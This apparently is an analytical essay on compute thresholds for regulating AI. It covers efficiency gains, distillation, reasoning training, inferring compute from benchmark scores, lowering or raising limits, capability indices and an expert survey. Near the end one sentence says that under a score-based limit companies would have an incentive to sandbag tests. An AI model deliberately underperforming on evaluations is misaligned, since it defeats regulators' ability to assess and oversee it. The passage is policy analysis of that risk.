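Most of the missing gain seemed to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and they better balanced the number of parameters with the amount of training text. In one comparison, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. If most progress comes from changes like these, developers limited to a fixed amount of compute would improve more slowly than historical rates suggest, and small developers would gain least.

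Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP in their experiments and extrapolated the results to 10^23. The Epoch essay calls this extrapolation heroic. It also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data can explain this more easily than innovations that need scale.

### Distillation, reasoning and longer answers

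The essay attributes most recent efficiency gains to data rather than to new algorithms. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add synthetic text generated by other models. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one, is an extreme case. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute.

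The 3% leaves out the compute used for the larger model. Analysts usually count only the small model's own training, which makes a distilled model look more efficient than the whole process was. Anthony Aguirre's proposed rule would correct this by adding the larger model's compute to the total. Under a cap that covered everyone, distillation would have been less useful because there would have been no larger models to distill.

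Reinforcement learning, in which software gives the model problems and rewards successful attempts, has also changed the relation between compute and capability. Epoch AI reports that until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining, the main run on text, as on everything after it. Around September 2024, they found ways to teach models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch estimates that the new training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the saving varies between benchmarks.

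OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, but Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 very likely took more training compute. Epoch illustrates the reason with hypothetical round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With new post-training methods, the same $2 million could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining.

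OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it chose to use less compute because it was short of time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a big model, and suitable problems, which take time to create. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed the new training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch expected larger runs to return with GPT-6, because developers were increasing reasoning compute so fast that it would soon make up much of the total.

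Epoch found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That would put them below about 6 x 10^25 FLOP, under the American limit of 10^26. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but they did not always produce the best models. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at an estimated 5.2 x 10^25 FLOP, did not clearly outperform its rivals.

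Reasoning models also do more computation each time they answer. A developer can let a model write a longer chain of reasoning, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses these methods, though the figures are illustrative rather than experimental. None of the training thresholds the paper surveys imposes duties based on the computation a model uses to answer.

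### Working backwards from test scores

Epoch's method of estimating undisclosed compute from test scores, which it used for GPT-4 Turbo among others, has four steps:

1. Researchers collect benchmark scores for models whose compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They use only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because the models they want to estimate are probably efficient too.
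3. They read off the compute that would correspond to the secretive model's score on each benchmark.
4. They take the median of the results.

Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and then estimating their compute. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen2, the estimate was 3.4 x 10^24 FLOP, close to the true value of 3.0 x 10^24. For DeepSeek-V2, it was 4.6 x 10^24 FLOP against a true value of 1.0 x 10^24, because DeepSeek's training was far more efficient than the curve implied.

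The method can also underestimate compute when a large model scores poorly for the compute used to train it. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 have almost the same ECI score. Epoch estimated 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 from xAI's hardware and published statements, but only 6.4 x 10^25 for GPT-4.5 from its test results. When Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's cost, it assumed a range of chip counts and training times that would imply between 1.1 x 10^26 and 5.0 x 10^26 FLOP if the chips were H100s running at 35% utilization.

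Compute estimates inferred from models' scores are useful for filling gaps in a database, but they cannot show that compute tracks capability. They are calculated by assuming that it does, so a model with better scores gets a higher estimate. Epoch used this method for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus, so a chart that included those estimates would make compute look like a better proxy for capability than it is.

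A regulator that enforced a compute limit by inferring compute from scores would face the same circularity, because it would in effect be limiting scores. It could flag an efficient company that stayed under the compute limit and miss an inefficient one that exceeded it. Epoch itself does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also reflect the compute they use when answering.

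### Lowering the limit each year

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. This would hardly have mattered during the letter's six-month pause. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, it falls by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 in six months, which is within the uncertainty about GPT-4's own training compute. Over several years, the threshold would have to fall by a very large factor, and a regulator would have to watch far more computers.

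| Annual fall | Limit after three years | H100s needed to reach it in six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP | 3,800 |
| 3 times | 7.8 x 10^23 FLOP | 140 |
| 10 times | 2.1 x 10^22 FLOP | 4 |

The chip counts assume 35% utilization. Inspectors can find 3,800 chips in a data centre, but four would be harder to find because they fit in a single server. Researchers would have to agree on the rate before anyone could write it into law, and current estimates are consistent with either of the lower rows. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that small training runs benefit less from new methods, a schedule based on leading models would also lower the limit too quickly and catch developers whose models were weaker than GPT-4.

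Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts that thresholds would have to fall and asks how long governments could keep lowering them. (Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who warned about sudden jumps after a ban.) Barnett argues that a compute limit works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and everything below the limit stays harmless. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, compute limits would probably be unworkable. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict research into more efficient training, including by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. FLI's pause was much less restrictive because it left laboratories free to improve their methods.

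Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold might also need to rise. Regulators may learn that the models above it are mostly harmless. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers smaller companies, for which the duties are a heavier burden, and supervising them all costs regulators more. Society may also become better at withstanding attacks and accidents involving AI. These are good reasons to raise a threshold for reporting and testing, but they apply less well to a ban meant to hold capability at GPT-4's level, because its threshold would have to fall whenever methods improve.

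Whether the threshold needs to rise or fall, someone needs the power to change it quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points to the EU, where the Commission can update the threshold without going back through the full Parliament. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a harsher view from the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

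### Measuring capability directly

Capability tests would catch an efficient model that a compute limit misses, but nobody can run them before training. Early drafts of California's Senate Bill 1047 tried to address this by covering models expected to perform as well as those above the bill's compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes testing existing models and using the results to adjust the compute threshold for future ones. Developers would still know the limit in advance. The limit would reflect recent methods, but with a delay, because a breakthrough would affect the threshold only after someone had trained a model with it and the regulator had tested that model. The paper argues against using tests alone to trigger a pause, since they cannot reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for.

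A regulator could instead define "more powerful than GPT-4" as a higher score on the ECI. This would match the letter's ordinary meaning better than any FLOP threshold, and it would not require knowing how OpenAI trained GPT-4. But the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, which has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, is a serious obstacle. The low end equals the score of Google's 2022 model PaLM, and the high end is above every version of GPT-4o. A slightly updated GPT-4 from June 2023 scores 121.9, four points below the original. A rule would need a margin of several points to avoid treating such differences as real. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by about six points a year, so a four-point margin would have let through about eight months of progress.

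The index also requires results from at least four benchmarks, so a model gets a score only after training. That score can shift when Epoch adds new models and tests. Under a limit based on the index, a legal model could therefore become illegal without changing.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one involving images. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, so a limit based on that score could miss a model that is very good at cyberattacks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into four parts, including scientific knowledge and the ability to carry out tasks independently. A new model could be above GPT-4 on one of these scales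 and below it on another, and a regulator would again have to decide what "more powerful" meant.

Companies now have an incentive to do well on benchmarks, and some train their models specifically for them. Epoch reduces this problem by running some tests itself. Under a legal limit, companies would instead have an incentive to score low, so a regulator would have to watch for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

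### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this evidence. Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that better methods weaken the link between a fixed number of FLOP and a level of risk, but they expected this to happen gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust. They also did not consider finding a better method a form of evasion, because it is real progress. They still wanted compute as the first filter, since capability tests come too late to help a regulator choose which models to examine. But they would combine it with other measures, such as a capability test or a minimum number of users.

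The reply works well for a threshold that leads to reporting and testing. Such a threshold does not have to rank models correctly as long as it catches the ones that most need attention, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has missed some important models. DeepSeek-R1 took less than half that much compute, yet it scored within three points of o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. A regulator who relied on compute alone would have missed R1, one of the most capable models in the world at the time. A second condition based on test results or number of users would have caught it soon after release. The same fix would not work for a ban on training, because a condition that applies after release cannot prevent the training run.

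Experts were already divided over compute thresholds in the autumn of 2024. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. Responses varied most, though only by a small margin, on the statement that some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute. Support for a single compute threshold averaged -0.53 on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

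Participants from outside the private sector tended to agree that compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny (average 0.79), while those from the private sector leaned slightly against it (average -0.17). Companies would bear the burden of that scrutiny, which may explain part of the difference, but they also know more about how easily a developer can improve a model without a larger training run.

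Schuett and colleagues also received 45 responses to a public consultation. Twenty-five respondents called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 said thresholds could quickly become outdated. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold, three thought compute alone was sufficient, and four strongly opposed using it.

Most of the answers date from the weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, before DeepSeek-R1 and the other strong models with small training runs. The survey did not ask about a pause at GPT-4's level. Despite their disagreements, the experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks, and a ban on every training run above 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP would rely on compute alone.
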